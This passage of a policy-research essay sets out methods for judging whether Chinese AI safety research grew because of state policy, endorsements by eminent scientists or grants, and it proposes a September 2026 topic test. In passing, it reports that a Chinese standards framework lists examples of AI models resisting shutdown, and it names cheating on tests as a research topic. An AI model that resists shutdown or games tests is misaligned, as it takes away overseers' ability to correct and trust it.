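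The main assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the event, but with so little data, several trends are plausible. Chinese output averaged 7 papers a month from April to December 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, mostly before anyone could have responded to the plenum. These two averages give very different forecasts for June 2025, when Concordia counted 36 papers.

| Assumed path without the plenum | Forecast for June 2025 | Apparent effect |
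|---|---|---|
| Output stays at its 2024 average | 18 | +18 |
| Output keeps rising by the same number of papers a month | about 30 | about +6 |
| Output keeps rising by the same percentage a month | about 50 | about −14 |

So the same 36 papers could mean that the plenum doubled output, raised it slightly, or came before a slowdown.

An analyst could subtract the trend in foreign safety papers from the trend in Chinese ones, which would remove any worldwide jump in early 2025. The analyst could also repeat the calculation with false dates. If an imaginary event in March 2024 is followed by as large a jump as the real event, the real jump is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

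When the national total is 18 papers a month, chance alone makes the difference between two half-year averages vary by about 2.4 papers a month, so a real rise of fewer than five would be hard to detect. The science foundation's targeted safety grants could directly fund perhaps three papers a month, so the national total is unlikely to show whether they worked.

### Groups near an endorser and groups far away

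A common shock reaches everyone, but a professor's encouragement probably reaches the people down the corridor first. A difference-in-differences study uses this by comparing the change among groups close to an endorsing scientist with the change among similar groups far away. It would proceed in five steps:

1. Choose an endorsement with a clear date.
2. Define closeness using only earlier facts, such as shared papers, a shared institute, or having been the scientist's student.
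3. Match each close group with distant groups of similar size, subject, reputation and past safety output.
4. Check that the two sets were on the same path before the endorsement.
5. Subtract the distant groups' change from the close groups' change.

The data needed are authors' names and affiliations, their earlier papers, and the number of safety papers each group published over several years. Suppose the groups averaged the following numbers of safety papers.

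| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close groups | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Distant groups | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Difference | 1 | 3 | +2 |

The endorsement added an estimated two papers a year to each close group's output. Judging by the distant groups, each close group would have gained the other three papers anyway.

Now suppose newspapers also reported the endorsement, and this spillover led the distant groups to write one of their three extra papers. Without the endorsement they would have gained two papers, so the effect on the close groups was three, and the estimate is too low. If a famous scientist influenced the whole country equally, this method would estimate no effect.

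Unequal prior trends cause the opposite error in this example. Suppose there was no spillover, but the close groups had already been gaining one more paper a year than the distant groups. They would then have gained four papers even without the endorsement, so its effect would be one paper instead of two. If spillover and unequal trends were both present at these sizes, the errors would cancel out and the estimate of two would be correct by chance.

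Comparing growth rates in the table can also mislead. The close groups grew 3.5-fold and the distant groups fourfold, so an analyst using these rates would conclude that the endorsement did harm. Matching groups that start at the same level avoids this problem.

Yao is a poor choice for the study because he has spoken about AI risk since around 2020 and gave his best-known warning in October 2023, when much else was happening. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University is a better choice because he first warned publicly about self-improving AI in July 2025, a clearer date, and Concordia's figures continue for nine months after that. National policy affected both his colleagues and the comparison groups, so the subtraction should remove most of its effect. But Zheng had lectured to the Politburo in April, which may have impressed his own university more than others, so any effect could be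 partly due to that invitation rather than the warning.

### What studies of eminent scientists found

The nearest precedent is a study of prestige in American life science. In the working paper *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012; journal version 2014) asked whether papers attract more citations merely because their authors become more prestigious. They studied researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, had appointed as investigators.

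HHMI investigators get resources as well as honor, and resources can lead to better science. Azoulay and colleagues therefore counted citations only to papers that the winners had published before their appointment, which the new resources could not have improved. Judges are also likely to choose people whose work is already gaining attention, so the researchers paired each paper with one by a close contender who had not won. MIT News reports that the papers in each pair came from the same journal, at the same time, and had the same early pattern of citations.

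The sample had 3,636 papers by 424 investigators and as many controls. After the appointments, the investigators' papers received 12 percent more citations than expected. The effect was nearly twice as large in lower-profile journals, and it was also larger for new areas of research and for scientists who were less well known before. It faded quickly. The effect looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientist, and not of each paper.

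That last result suggests that rough controls for laboratory quality would not remove the selection bias from a comparison of signers with non-signers in China. The comparison groups have to be on the same path, as the paired papers were.

The size of the effect applies less well to Yao's case. A prize raises a person's standing, whereas Yao used the standing he already had to raise that of a subject. Changing research topic can also take years and affect a career, while citing a paper takes a few seconds, so prestige might persuade fewer people to do it. On the other hand, prestige mattered most where quality was uncertain, and in 2023 few Chinese professors could have judged whether work on deceptive models was good.

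A version of the study could track citations to safety papers published before October 2023. If the warnings made the subject respectable in China, Chinese authors' citations to those papers should have risen more afterwards than foreign authors' citations, compared with similar papers on other subjects. Xi's initiative could have had the same effect, so the analyst would need to check whether the rise was larger among people close to the scientists who signed.

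Azoulay and colleagues also describe Simcoe and Waguespack's study of proposals for internet standards. In some announcements, the abbreviation "et al." hid the name of an eminent author by chance. Readers downloaded those proposals less often than ones where it hid a little-known name. Researchers could run a similar test in China by showing doctoral students the same project description and telling a random half that Yao had endorsed the topic. Another group could see a line from the Third Plenum decision instead. Such a survey would measure what students say they would choose rather than what they do, but it could compare the influence of the scientist and the state without any problem of timing.

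Senior scientists can also hold a subject back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders, who had not collaborated with the scientist, published about 8 percent more, drew on different earlier work, and were more likely to write heavily cited papers. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

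If Chinese computer science works the same way, Yao's warning could have mattered because it weakened the authority of professors who thought the subject was silly. Safety research would then have grown in departments led by skeptics, once they retired or lost influence, as well as near the endorsers. If the study's pattern holds, Yao's collaborators may do less safety research after he retires, while others carry on. But the deaths in the study were mostly in mature fields with established leaders, whereas frontier AI safety in China is so new that few people have had time to dominate it.

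### Winners and narrow losers

Grants offer a cleaner comparison, in principle. Reviewers score proposals, and the agency funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cutoff are usually about as good as those just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. An analyst would collect the scores, keep only the applicants near the cutoff, and count each team's safety papers for several years before and after the decision.

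This comparison assumes that nobody raised a favored applicant's score above the funding cutoff. If an official did this for a well-connected professor, the funded and rejected applicants would differ in more than luck. The comparison also requires the names and scores of rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish, so the NSFC would have to provide them.

The targeted safety calls are too small for a useful comparison between teams that narrowly won grants and teams that narrowly lost. The NSFC's November 2024 program probably funded three or four safety projects. With four teams in each group, and output that typically varies by three papers a year between teams, the grants would have to add more than four papers a year per team for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. General grants are more promising because many more people apply. An analyst could make the same comparison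 among the applicants who had proposed safety projects.

Comparing funded and rejected applicants could show whether the money let researchers do more safety research, but not whether the state had given them the idea, because all of them had already decided to propose it. If rejected applicants went on to publish as many safety papers as funded ones, the grants were unnecessary, but the call for proposals might still have drawn both groups into the field. Testing whether it did would require comparing all applicants with similar researchers who did not apply, including what each group had worked on before the call.

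In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much more expected funding it took to get scientists to apply for work on less familiar topics. Myers compared the topics requested in calls for research from the US National Institutes of Health with what scientists had been doing, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money.

By that standard, the NSFC's first alignment grants, at 500,000 yuan for a year, could hardly have persuaded a professor to leave an unrelated subject. They might have been enough for someone who already worked on language models and only had to apply the same methods to jailbreaks. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and skills, but many Chinese AI researchers had less to change when they moved into safety. Funding could therefore have persuaded more of them to switch than Myers' result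 suggests, but they could also have switched without it.

### References and borrowed phrases

Papers contain some evidence of where their ideas came from. To study it, researchers would first collect the full text of the Chinese safety papers, a matched set of Chinese papers on other AI topics, and foreign papers on the same safety topics. They would then record every mention of the scientists' statements, official documents and foreign safety work, and where in the paper each mention occurs.

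A citation that explains a paper's choice of test cases is better evidence of influence than one in the introduction, which may only be polite. Chinese authors may leave out a source that influenced them if it is foreign or politically awkward, so a missing citation is weaker evidence than a citation.

Distinctive phrases can help trace influence where citations are missing. Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", for example, has a known Chinese source and date. "Intelligence explosion" is less useful because it came from abroad.

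The closest existing work on China is a study of AI research in general by Min and colleagues. They compared the dates of Chinese policy statements with the growth in papers to see which came first, but had no comparison group unaffected by the policies. They could therefore describe how policy and research rose together, but not estimate how much policy added. It would still be useful to separate, as they did, papers written entirely in China from those with American or other foreign coauthors. If the worldwide trend reached China through personal contact, joint papers on safety should have increased before purely Chinese ones.

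They also measured how far China's topics lagged behind America's, and the same could be done for each safety topic. If Chinese researchers took up a subject such as deception a few months after American researchers did, the interest probably came from abroad. If they took it up earlier, or after a Chinese statement that nobody abroad had noticed, it is worth looking for a cause within China.

The most informative topics are those that only the state or only the scientists have mentioned. In late 2025, China's official white paper on arms control mentioned the risk of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. AI Safety in China noted that the white paper did not mention AI's possible role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks. In April 2026, the scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting stressed cyberattacks. If Chinese papers on chemical misuse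 increased more than foreign ones in 2026, while those on biological misuse did not, that would suggest state policy was the cause. However, the numbers would be small, and a single laboratory with a new data set could produce the whole increase.

### Asking the researchers

Interviews with researchers who switched to AI safety would be the most direct evidence, but nobody has published a systematic set. An interviewer could take a random sample of first and last authors from Concordia's database and ask each one when they began their first safety project and what else they had considered. The interviewer should ask these questions before mentioning Yao or the Third Plenum, because people readily agree with an explanation they have just heard.

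The sample also has to include researchers who considered working on safety and decided against it. If they had heard the same warnings and read the same party documents as those who switched, neither the warnings nor the documents can explain why only some switched.

Memory is unreliable after three years, and people may give the answer that suits them. A professor with a state grant may credit national policy, then tell a foreign visitor that a meeting with Bengio inspired the work. Dated records, such as a thesis proposal, a grant application or the first version of a project's code, can show whether the work began before the event that supposedly inspired it.

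People who follow policy closely already give this kind of answer about the government. One said on ChinaTalk that official thinking on AI safety had changed largely in response to the technology itself, and also because groups within China had raised the issue and got some attention from the leadership. A similar answer from researchers would support the common-shock explanation without ruling out the others.

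### Tracing a single decision

Some questions concern one document, so there is nothing to average. Process tracing works more like a detective's investigation. The analyst lists the steps by which a cause would have produced the result, and then looks for evidence of each step. What a piece of evidence is worth depends on how likely it would be if the explanation were true, compared with how likely it would be if it were false:

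new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

A hoop test rules out any explanation that fails it. For example, the first IDAIS statement could have led Xi to call for human control of AI in his 2023 initiative only if the officials who drafted the initiative were able to read the statement first. The statement came out 13 days after the initiative, so this explanation fails unless someone can show that the officials saw a private draft.

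Passing a hoop test, which checks a condition that a claim must meet to be true, is only weak evidence for the claim. For example, if Chinese scientists persuaded TC260 to make preventing loss of control a principle of its framework in September 2025, they must have argued for it beforehand. They had, but they would have done so whether or not TC260 was listening, and foreign reports had made the same argument.

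For the 2025 framework, dated drafts would nearly settle the matter if they showed that the principle was missing until a scientist proposed it in writing, and that it then appeared in that scientist's words. No such drafts are public. The closest available evidence is a commentary on the internet regulator's website by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily. Wang may have helped to write the principle, but a regulator that had written it alone would also want a respected laboratory to explain it.

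Some invented numbers show the difference between the tests. Suppose we start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false.

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Failing to find conclusive evidence for a cause barely changes our view, and it should change it even less in China. The committee's drafts and the leadership's papers are closed, so we would be unlikely to find such evidence even if it existed.

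The founding of CnAISDA may be the best case for this method, because Singer and colleagues have already described how some of China's leading AI thinkers built it. The missing evidence is a record of why officials approved it. A memo in which officials cited the scientists' proposal as their reason would strongly support the scientists' influence, while one in which they discussed only China's exclusion from the international network would count against it. Either memo would help explain why officials approved CnAISDA, but not why the number of safety papers grew.

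### September 2026

The state and senior scientists usually recommend similar things, so it is hard to tell which of them researchers are following. In September 2026, Chinese officials publicly opposed a proposal that some safety advocates supported.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

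Yet Chinese officials were also giving warnings. The regulator had warned of loss of control shortly before, and that weekend the minister of state security published an essay on AI risks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports the warnings and the refusal together. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which includes examples of models resisting shutdown, came out in the middle of the month.

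An official who was very worried about loss of control could still have rejected Amodei's essay, because it did more than ask for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), it also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

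TC260 does not favor slowing down either. Its framework makes AI innovation and development the first priority and treats risk prevention as the starting point. It proposes controlling risk through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The foreign ministry was not simply dismissing safety, since its senior official for AI had told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither agreed to slow anything down, according to Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project.

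The state was encouraging research on how to control powerful AI while discouraging talk of building it more slowly. Officials and senior scientists both want research on control, so a rise in papers on loss of control would not show which group researchers were following. Research on slowing down is more informative because some Chinese scientists have supported a pause, including Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, who signed the open letter of March 2023. This research includes work on which test results should stop a training run and on how countries could verify that others had stopped. Implementing the 2024 IDAIS statement against autonomous self-improvement would also require a way to detect and halt it.

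| Topic of later papers | If researchers follow the state | If they follow these scientists | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, containment, cheating on tests | Rises | Rises | No |
| Monitoring of AI agents, emergency response | Rises faster than other safety topics | Rises no faster than other safety topics | Yes |
| When to halt development, and how to verify a halt | Stays level or falls | Rises | Yes |

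The relevant papers should appear between mid-December 2026 and mid-June 2027, as should the first responses to version 3.0. The American calls for a slowdown will probably lead to more research on halting AI outside China too, so Chinese papers on the subject should be compared with foreign ones, as in the topic test for TC260's framework. The number of Chinese papers would have to grow faster than the number of foreign ones to suggest that Chinese scientists were the cause.

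Concordia's count covers technical work, but much of the research on slowing down is about policy, so someone would have to search for those papers separately. They would also have to read the papers rather than rely on titles, because a cautious author might describe a plan for halting development as "emergency response". The effect would also need to be large. If Chinese researchers wrote 30 papers on a topic in the six months before September and 60 in the later window, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but a rise from 30 to 45 would be less clear.

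The test also depends on the scientists continuing to disagree with the government. Zhou and Xue Lan joined Bengio that summer at a forum in Shanghai whose subjects, according to AI Safety in China, included self-improving AI, but that was before the foreign ministry spoke. If Chinese scientists now avoid the question of slowing down, a lack of papers on it could mean either that students followed the state directly or that they followed their professors, who had followed the state.
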